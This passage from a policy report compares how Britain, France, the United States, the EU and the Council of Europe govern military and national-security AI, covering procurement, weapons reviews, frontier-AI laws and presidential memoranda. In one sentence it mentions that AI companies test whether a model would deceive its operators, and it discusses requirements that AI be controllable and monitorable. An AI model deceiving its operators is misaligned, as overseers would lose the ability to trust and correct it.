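That shortage weakens the whole procedure. A senior officer can sign a statement without much technical knowledge, but someone has to judge whether the verification data is good enough and whether a supplier's claims are plausible. The report also found that suppliers varied in quality and that organisations needed more consistent contract terms. It concluded that the amount of oversight matched the amount of AI in use, but the evidence came from the organisations using the AI.

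Outside researchers have found similar problems. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies practical difficulties in applying them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that contracts do not yet include the duty to keep monitoring a model. A supplier whose software passes every test might therefore have no obligation to help if the software stops recognising enemy tanks when their camouflage changes.

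The ministry has tried to make the rules easier to follow. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to how the ministry expects developers to design AI and provide evidence that it works. The handbook may help with the lack of guidance, but not with the shortage of people.

In early 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee noted that the Ministry of Defence had missed several targets in its digital strategy, according to Guidehouse's *Defence AI readiness*. Teams will find it harder to monitor AI if the networks and data they need arrive late, though the committee's finding wasn't about JSP 936.

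### France's in-house agency

France created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. For decades the defence ministry had mostly paid others to develop its technology, but AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told a parliamentary committee that AI required the ministry to bring expertise back in-house (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

AMIAD had 105 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed to have 300 experts by the end of 2026. It planned for about three-quarters of its recruits to be technical. Rondepierre wanted one in ten staff to come from the armed forces, so that officers would learn about AI and take that knowledge back to their units. The agency has its main site at Bruz, in Brittany, and a research centre near Paris.

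The ministry planned to spend more than €2 billion on AI by 2030, but AMIAD doesn't control all of it. The ministry's arms procurement agency still runs many projects, including work on a combat drone.

AMIAD builds some products itself, orders others from companies, and develops some jointly with them. In *Ordre du jour*, a speech he gave as armed forces minister, Lecornu (2024) promised that AMIAD would be able to meet some of the military's needs alone. Rondepierre told the committee that he had no reason to ask his own engineers to make something a company could supply at the right quality, price and speed. But he thought France needed its own capacity for AI connected with nuclear deterrence.

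The agency's early work included an anti-drone gun that helps its operator aim, and tools for detecting deepfakes. It also delivered a chatbot for the ministry in 2024, apparently GenIAl. The chatbot alone, like NIPRGPT in the United States, isn't evidence that its makers trained a language model from scratch.

Before it created AMIAD, France had started building ARTEMIS.IA, a large platform that brings together military data from different sources and uses AI to help analysts search it. France relied on two domestic companies, Thales and Atos, to develop the platform instead of doing the work inside the ministry. The companies formed a joint venture called Athea for the project.

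### A classified supercomputer

France's Ministère des Armées ordered a classified AI supercomputer from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange. The machine, at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris, is also called Asgard but is unrelated to the British army's project. The ministry expected it to be fully working by the end of 2025 and called it the most powerful classified machine for AI in Europe. The ministry inaugurated it in September 2025, according to AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*.

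The machine can process data classified as secret. Before it opened, AMIAD's director said in an interview, the Ministère des Armées' *Bertrand Rondepierre*, that the ministry had no computer that could do this on the scale the agency needed. AMIAD can now adapt models to military material without sending that material to a company's servers.

The agency still has far less computing power than the leading AI companies. Rondepierre told the parliamentary committee that retraining a large language model for defence in a fairly reasonable time would require the ministry's entire computer. He also warned that the machine would be obsolete within a few years. The agency can fine-tune models or train smaller, specialised ones, but it could not realistically keep up with frontier developers.

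Secrecy makes some projects harder too. Rondepierre said that France still protected secret data much as it once protected paper documents locked in safes. An AI system might need intelligence reports, equipment records and battlefield data together, but the ministry keeps them apart at different levels of classification. American agencies face the same problem with compartments, and a government doesn't avoid it by building the model itself.

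### The agreement with Mistral

Mistral gives the French military access to stronger general-purpose models than AMIAD could easily train. The ministry's three-year framework agreement with the company took effect with a formal notice on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

AMIAD oversees the agreement, which covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists them all. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads but also does a great deal of civilian research, so its inclusion doesn't show that Mistral's models are involved in weapons design.

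*Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) reports that the French military uses AI for tasks including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and helping to run Pendragon, an experimental unit of military robots. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and on models that can run inside military equipment. Any of these models would count as state-built if AMIAD customised and controlled it.

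Relying on a French company protects France from US government orders, but not from a dispute with the company. In such a dispute, France would be better placed than a government with no technical staff, because AMIAD's engineers could keep an existing model running or adapt an open-weight one.

France also relies on American technology. An American company helped build its classified supercomputer, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) warns that dependence on the United States for software, cloud services and AI has become a central issue for the French military's freedom of action.

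In June 2026 the French government declared defence AI an essential security interest, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle*. The ministry said it had to control and protect the technology from design to use in operations. The arms procurement agency has also begun reviewing its contracts. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the procurement agency wants manufacturers to build systems that can accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. Otherwise, a manufacturer's closed system could be unable to run AMIAD's software.

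A preference for French suppliers can make European funding harder to get. Mistral, Thales and Safran are leading work on a command system called Arcadia, for which France sought European funding. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that the bid failed, at least for now, because the project was considered too exclusively French. The successful projects each involved about ten companies from several countries.

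### When does France consider a weapon fully autonomous?

France's defence ministry has had an ethics committee since 2020. In a 2021 opinion, the committee said that France should not use fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond the limits people had set, and could decide what to do without any assessment of the situation by the military command. The committee would accept weapons with some autonomous functions if a human commander set their limits and remained responsible for them. This distinction is now central to the French position.

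An enemy can jam a drone's radio link. Rondepierre told deputies that a commander might approve each strike, but that this is impossible if nobody can communicate with the drone. The commander could instead set conditions in advance, such as which vehicles the drone may attack, where and for how long. The drone would then choose a target itself within those limits.

The French distinction seems to allow this, as long as the drone cannot change its orders. Many people would still call the drone autonomous, because no human would approve the particular strike. The commander's control depends largely on how narrow the orders are. An order to attack tanks in an empty valley for the next ten minutes gives the commander much more control than an order to attack military vehicles anywhere in a city that day.

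The ethics committee advises the minister, who can turn its opinions into policy or reject them, but the committee cannot block a weapon. Military AI also has to comply with the laws of war, and France reviews whether new weapons are lawful. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### Two ways of controlling military AI

The two countries differ in how much they expect people to understand an AI system. Rondepierre told deputies that the engineers who make a system know exactly what it does and can explain it. But JSP 936 accepts that explaining an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible" and relies on testing to show how the system performs overall.

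For modern language models, the British position seems more realistic. Engineers may know how they trained a model and still be surprised by its answer to an unusual question. Having those engineers inside the government doesn't solve this, but it makes failures easier to investigate.

The main strength of the British approach is that people know in advance which questions a project team must answer and who has to approve the project. Its weakness is that the ministry may lack the experts to judge a supplier's answers. The French approach starts with the experts at AMIAD, who can examine a company's model, build an alternative for some jobs and work directly with the soldiers who will use it.

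But AMIAD also has an interest in showing that its own products work. Rondepierre stressed that the agency did not write the ministry's ethical rules. He said that if deputies asked about a particular system, he could give them concrete proof that his staff had followed those rules. The offer is useful only if deputies know enough about the system to ask, and the proof would come from the people who built it. India's DRDO has a similar conflict of interest.

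Each country could borrow from the other. Britain could hire more engineers who can test suppliers' claims, and France could require regular written statements for every important system, in addition to answering questions as they arise. A defence AI centre planned for Rennes in summer 2027 might also help. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) reports that several allied countries will use it to develop and evaluate military AI. Their engineers would have less reason to defend a French system than French engineers would, but France would have to let them see enough of it to evaluate it.

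In April 2026, Cormier-Bouligeon (2026), in *Amendement n° 731 (Rect)*, proposed setting aside €500 million for AI that supports military command and requiring a yearly report to parliament on the subject. The French National Assembly rejected the amendment. Deputies can still question AMIAD's director, but at the 2025 hearing he said he could not discuss the agency's secret cyber work in public and offered to tell them more later.

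## Do laws for commercial AI developers apply to governments?

Laws for commercial AI developers mostly don't apply to governments, at least when they use AI for defence or intelligence, but the laws exclude governments in different ways. The European Union exempts military AI no matter who builds it, so the exemption covers military AI from Mistral as well as from the French defence ministry. New York's law covers only developers outside government, whatever their models are for. International law binds armies that use AI, but it doesn't require anything like a company's safety framework.

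### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to public bodies as well as companies. Its definition of a "provider", the organisation responsible for a system, includes public authorities. Some duties fall mainly on public authorities. For example, they must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, according to a legal overview, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. A French welfare office that built its own software to decide who gets benefits would have to follow the act.

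A defence ministry avoids these duties through Article 2(3), which exempts systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" (both quotations are from the copy on *Article 2*, a page of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the act).

ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, complained that an earlier draft did not make clear whether the exemption covered a company that developed a military system on its own initiative, before any government had ordered one. The final wording seems to exempt such companies, so a company that builds targeting software to sell only to armies would be exempt even before it has a customer.

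The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, it has to make the product comply because ordinary policing is not an exempt purpose, although the army's own use stays exempt. The official explanation of the clause, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, also covers systems that change purpose. If an army lends its drone-image software to a civil protection service looking for flood survivors, the act applies to that use, even if the loan is temporary. The service then has to make sure the software complies, which may be difficult if the army won't reveal how it trained the software. If an army adopts a commercial system, its military use of that system falls outside the act.

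The recital justifies the military exemption partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate" framework for defence. This argument is reasonable for weapons, since the law of war already governs attacks, but much weaker for an intelligence agency that searches its own citizens' messages in peacetime. For national security work, the recital relies instead on each country's own laws, which vary.

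It can also be hard to tell where national security ends. A police unit that investigates both terrorism and ordinary crime might use one system for both. According to an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, this difficulty will probably limit the exemption's effect, and a future court ruling might narrow it. In 2020, the EU's top court held that governments ordering phone companies to hand over data could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security.

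### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, help other businesses understand the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. If the model has "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, the company must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

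A defence ministry that trains a model only for its own staff has none of these obligations, because it does not put the model on the market. A bank with a purely internal model would usually be outside these rules too, so the military exemption is not the only reason they don't apply to the ministry.

Mistral still has these duties for a model it sells to the public, even if the French armed forces also use it. The ministry therefore benefits indirectly, because it starts with a model that Mistral has had to document. But if AMIAD fine-tunes a copy on secret material, the act doesn't require anyone to test the new version.

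### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but a signatory is not fully bound until it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty sets stricter rules for governments than for companies. Each country that joins must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a country can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through other measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this difference to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe, whose human rights law mainly concerns what states do.

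Article 3 then exempts most of the systems in this report from the treaty. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, and that exclusion has no such condition. The European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal for an EU decision on the treaty that the Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes defence.

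An intelligence agency's chatbot and an army's targeting system therefore have slightly different legal positions. Critics of the chatbot can cite the condition on national security, but it adds little to what human rights law already required. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which Opinio Juris cites, the exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it covers contractors as well as the agency.

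### The American executive order

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for testing companies' models.

The order required officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

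Those limits resulted from a political fight. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary approach, while others wanted mandatory testing.

The order contains nothing specific about models the government trains. It mentions government computer systems, including national security systems, but only to improve their defences. If the NSA trained a model better at hacking than any company's, the order would not require anyone to test it. The NSA could run the classified tests on its own model, but the early-access arrangement makes sense only when an outside developer is preparing a release. Trump dealt with the national security agencies' own use of AI separately, in NSPM-11.

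Some critics doubt that the system is really voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls ended public access to both models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

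The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government imposed the export controls under a different legal power, so they don't make the order compulsory. OpenAI's statement shows that the company changed its plans because the government asked, but not that it feared punishment. Still, a company deciding whether to cooperate would have known what had just happened to Anthropic.

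The public can't check how the system works. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's critique. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A company's model may therefore get a secret test from an outside body before its release, but the order provides no similar outside test for the NSA's own models.

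### California and New York

Two American states have made some safety duties compulsory. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*).

The California and New York laws are very similar. Both cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Serious safety incidents must be reported to the authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone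 is in imminent danger. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53, the California law, a "very light-touch approach" because it concentrates on transparency.

Both laws define a developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "person" includes individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everyone on the list is outside government, so a federal agency is not a developer. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not define "person" in the relevant chapter. But its revenue test makes its main duties hard to apply to an agency, which gets its budget from the legislature and usually earns little.

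The laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company therefore doesn't have to plan for deaths that the military lawfully causes with its model, though it does have to consider whether terrorists could use the model to make a biological weapon. The exclusion covers any federal agency's lawful activity, whether or not it concerns defence.

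A company keeps its duties when it sells to the military. California's and New York's laws both require a public report when a developer supplies a new or substantially modified frontier model to someone else, and neither exempts government customers. A new military version of a company's model could therefore need its own report. The company may remove details to protect national security, but it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could perhaps prevent a report by putting a secrecy clause in the contract. New York's law has no such exception.

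Some government-backed models may be too small for these laws to cover anyway. Researchers commonly estimate the number of calculations used in training as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of word fragments in the training material. If Genesis-Science-1 used all of its roughly one trillion parameters for every fragment, it would pass the threshold of 10^26 calculations after about 17 trillion fragments. But models of this size usually use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so Genesis-Science-1 is probably well below the threshold.

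### Why can't a state regulate a federal agency?

California could not bring federal agencies under its law by adding them to its definition. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court has long held that states can't regulate the federal government without permission from Congress. In 1920, for example, it ruled that Maryland could not punish a postal driver for lacking a state driving licence. Congress has given states permission in some areas, such as pollution from federal sites, but not for AI safety.

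The private company that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, could plausibly be a "person" under SB 53 if it trained a frontier model. But in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a federal facility doing federal work is protected from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows such regulation. Having the Pentagon as a customer doesn't give OpenAI the same protection for its commercial business.

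Congress could also reduce states' power over companies. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

### What does bind governments?

Armies must follow the law of armed conflict, whoever made their software. They have to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These basic rules also bind countries that have not joined every treaty.

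Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country to decide whether using a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the country studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. A drone that picks its own targets therefore needs a review whether the army builds it or buys it.

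Britain, France and China have joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of US weapons since the 1970s. India has not joined and does not appear to have published a comparable procedure.

AI is difficult to review in this way. Suppose lawyers approve a drone after tests show that it reliably tells tanks from buses. If engineers then retrain it to recognise a new tank, it may make different mistakes, and the original tests may no longer show how it will behave. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers software that recommends targets to a person, since the software does not fire anything. Article 36 would not normally cover an intelligence agency's chatbot that summarises reports.

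Even a careful weapons review would miss much of what AI companies test for, such as whether a model would deceive its operators or what a thief could do with its weights. The lawyers doing the review only have to decide whether an army can use the weapon legally. Article 36 also lets each country review its own weapons and keep the results secret.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also made promises about military AI that no court can enforce. Most come from a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launched its own Political Declaration in 2023.

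| Country | The Hague summit, 2023 | US-led declaration, 2023 | Seoul summit, 2024 | A Coruña summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| India | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
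| France | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The US-led declaration is the closest of these to a safety standard. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These promises cover systems a government buys as well as those it builds. But the declaration sets no passing scores for the tests and has no inspectors.

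Support for such promises has weakened. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed its declaration, and the United States, which had endorsed an earlier one, did not. India has preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in UN talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, and voted against a General Assembly resolution on them in 2023. Britain has argued that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons, while France supports banning fully autonomous ones and regulating others.

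The countries agree more about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them, and President Biden and President Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Those commitments would still allow AI to help design a warhead or assess a possible attack.

### Purpose or builder?

The exemption in the EU AI Act depends on a system's purpose rather than on who builds it. The Act would apply to a chatbot that a French public research agency trained and released to the public, but not to a targeting system that a French company made only for armies.

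New York's law gives the opposite result because who builds a model matters more than its purpose. If the US Energy Department trained a frontier model itself for civilian science, it would not count as a developer. A large company that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon would still have to publish a safety framework if the model had the necessary connection to New York.

An AI system's purpose mainly determines whether the Council of Europe's treaty and the law on weapons reviews apply to it. The June executive order was written for outside developers whose models have strong cyber capabilities. China's chatbot rules depend on whether a service is open to the public, and India's data law lets the government exempt particular state bodies. Classification doesn't determine whether any of these rules apply, but it affects what the public can learn about compliance.

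These differences could influence who builds military AI. A European company can avoid the AI Act by making a system only for armies, so moving the work into a defence ministry would make little legal difference. In the United States, the state safety laws would no longer apply if a federal agency trained a frontier model instead of a company, even if the model and its risks stayed the same.

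## What rules govern national security AI in the United States?

The main American rules for national security AI come from presidential memoranda, so a new president can replace them without Congress's approval. President Biden issued a detailed set in October 2024. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and signed NSPM-11, a shorter memorandum that sets broad principles and leaves most of the details to later documents. Both memoranda cover AI that the government builds and AI that it buys.

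Two older sets of rules also matter. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies no matter who built the weapon. Intelligence agencies' rules for handling Americans' personal data can make it much harder to train a model than to buy one.

### Biden's framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, deals with companies as well as the government. In it, President Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to lead voluntary safety tests of companies' frontier models.

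The detailed rules for agencies were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It covered AI in national security systems that the government "developed, used, or procured", including AI that others built on its behalf. The rules therefore applied even when an agency trained a model itself.

The framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some bans were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained staff.

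Agencies could go ahead with other uses, called "high-impact", if they took extra precautions. This category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, safety or civil liberties. It would usually include classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, designing or testing biological materials that someone could accidentally turn into a weapon, and releasing malicious software that could spread by itself.

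Those last two resemble the dangers in companies' safety frameworks. But companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody plans to use it that way, while Biden's framework focused mainly on what an agency intended to do with a model. Under that framework, a general-purpose model that an agency used only to summarise reports might not have counted as high-impact, even if it could provide detailed information about viruses.

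An agency that wanted a model to search travel records for suspected terrorists, for example, first had to write a risk assessment explaining why AI would do the job better than the alternatives. If the benefits didn't "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was supposed to drop the project. It also had to test the model in realistic conditions, train the people who would use it, and take steps to stop them from trusting it too much. Where practicable, someone who had not worked directly on the system had to evaluate it.

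The agency also had to check the quality of the training data. If a company wouldn't share the data, the agency had to obtain a description of it. This is one of the few rules whose practical effect depended on who built the model, because an agency that trained its own model would already have the data.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find that following them would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency had to tell the president's national security adviser about each waiver within three days and send the adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses. The public was entitled to much less, mainly the number of waivers and a list of any categories a department had added to the framework's own.

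### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump organised the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) around four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Adoption means giving national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Trump blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy and for relying too much on single vendors.

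Under the adaptation pillar, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI. But where a commercial product is unsuitable because of "security or mission limitations", they may customise a model themselves or develop one internally. This is the memorandum's clearest permission for state-built AI. The memorandum doesn't define those limitations, require an agency to get approval before it starts building, or set extra safety tests for the result. Agencies that build AI should share it with other agencies where possible.

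Assurance is the pillar closest to what AI companies call safety. All AI the agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A research agent, for example, is steerable if its developers can get it to pursue the goals they choose, and controllable if staff can monitor it and correct it when necessary. Agencies must test for some of these qualities, but NSPM-11 sets no minimum scores.

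The same pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Trump signed this three months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Under this rule, a company that discovers dangerous behaviour in its model will have to persuade the government to stop using it. The rule also gives agencies a reason to build their own models, though not a very strong one, because a copy of a company's weights would give them much the same protection.

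NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, even if the company is a subcontractor. An agency can waive this rule for up to a year if it really needs the company. Waivers under Biden let an agency skip a safety precaution, while this Trump waiver lets it keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), told its clients to expect the four pillars to become contract requirements.

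Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for their organisations' compliance. The surveillance ban adds little protection, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. Biden's framework went further by banning particular practices and requiring privacy officials to report on AI every year.

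NSPM-11 contains no list of high-impact uses and no rule about nuclear weapons. The United States committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. That commitment was separate from NSM-25, so Trump did not cancel it when he rescinded the memorandum.

### The follow-up documents

Trump gave officials 90 or 120 days to fill in most of the details. The table lists the documents that matter most for safety.

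| Document | Due in 2026 | Who prepares it | Is it meant for the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | The Secretary of War | NSPM-11 doesn't say, but the 2023 version is public |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | NSPM-11 doesn't say |
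| Classified annex | 3 September | NSPM-11 doesn't say | No |
| Strategy for AI risk management, with basic security practices | 3 October | The Secretary of War and the heads of national intelligence and the NSA | Yes, after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | The same three officials | Only "where appropriate" |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09, although the deadline passed three months ago. The governance policy may matter more for most AI, because it is supposed to define what agencies must do before using a model and what they must report. Officials must make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary government AI, including memo M-25-21.

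In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. If a veterans' hospital used a model to decide which patients to treat first, for instance, the model would probably count as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs would then have to test it beforehand, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it and give patients a way to appeal. Most agencies also have to publish a yearly list of how they use AI.

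M-25-21 is structured like Biden's national security framework. Both single out high-impact uses, require testing and human oversight, and allow waivers. They differ most in what outsiders can find out and do. Agencies gave their national security inventories to a White House adviser, and a person flagged as a threat by a secret model would often never know there was anything to appeal.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed a week after NSPM-11, covers the security of the same computer systems. It makes NIST's cybersecurity standards the minimum for national security systems, unless the committee that oversees them decides otherwise. Agencies must count these systems every year and report serious incidents. The NSA's director can issue emergency orders to protect a system, even if a contractor runs it.

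NSPM-12 should make an AI model's weights harder to steal, but it deals with computer security in general, and the inventory doesn't have to say which systems contain AI. An agency might have to report that a hacker had altered a targeting model, but it might not have to report that the model had simply given bad advice. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but none of its instructions uses the term.

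### How much did Trump change?

EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, removed important protections and only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

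Other reviews were more favorable. Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlighting the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical staff. Nguyen and Horowitz gave it a mixed review.

The two presidents' policies arguably have more in common than their language suggests. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and warned that the country would otherwise lose ground to its competitors. Both presidents relied on private companies for the most advanced models, left the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive, and told agencies to test their systems and obey existing law. If the new governance policy follows M-25-21 closely, it could bring back many of Biden's precautions.

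But that depends on a document that can depart from M-25-21 wherever the officials writing it think appropriate. Trump removed the specific bans and precautions on 5 June and gave officials until September to replace them. Agencies still had their own policies in the meantime, so the change may have had little immediate effect on well-run programmes, though it had more effect on what the White House could demand of badly run ones.

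### When does a weapon need special approval?

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both weapons the military develops and those it buys. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it.

Senior officials have to review most such weapons twice. For example, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds needs approval from the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, before formal development begins. Before the military can field the drone, the policy head and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the head of acquisition.

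The drone's developers also have to show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask its operator what to do. If engineers later retrain the drone to attack tanks, the change may take it beyond what the officials approved, and it would then need both reviews again.

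Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, including missiles that attack only targets a person has chosen and systems that defend a base by shooting down incoming rockets under an operator's supervision. These weapons still need testing and approval through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human does not have to approve each strike. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch the radar-hunting drone. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. People often misunderstand this. For example, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon statement that,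 under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons, which leaves out a lot of military AI. For example, software that studies drone footage and recommends a building to strike may not need a senior review if an officer then orders the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right for software whose users rarely overrule it, since its errors can kill people as surely as a missile's can. But if the Pentagon applied the idea to every tool that helps to find a target, three of its most senior officials would have to review many minor programs.

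Trump's order to revise the directive within 90 days worried some in Congress. On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American soldiers by mistake, and whether it had briefed allies.

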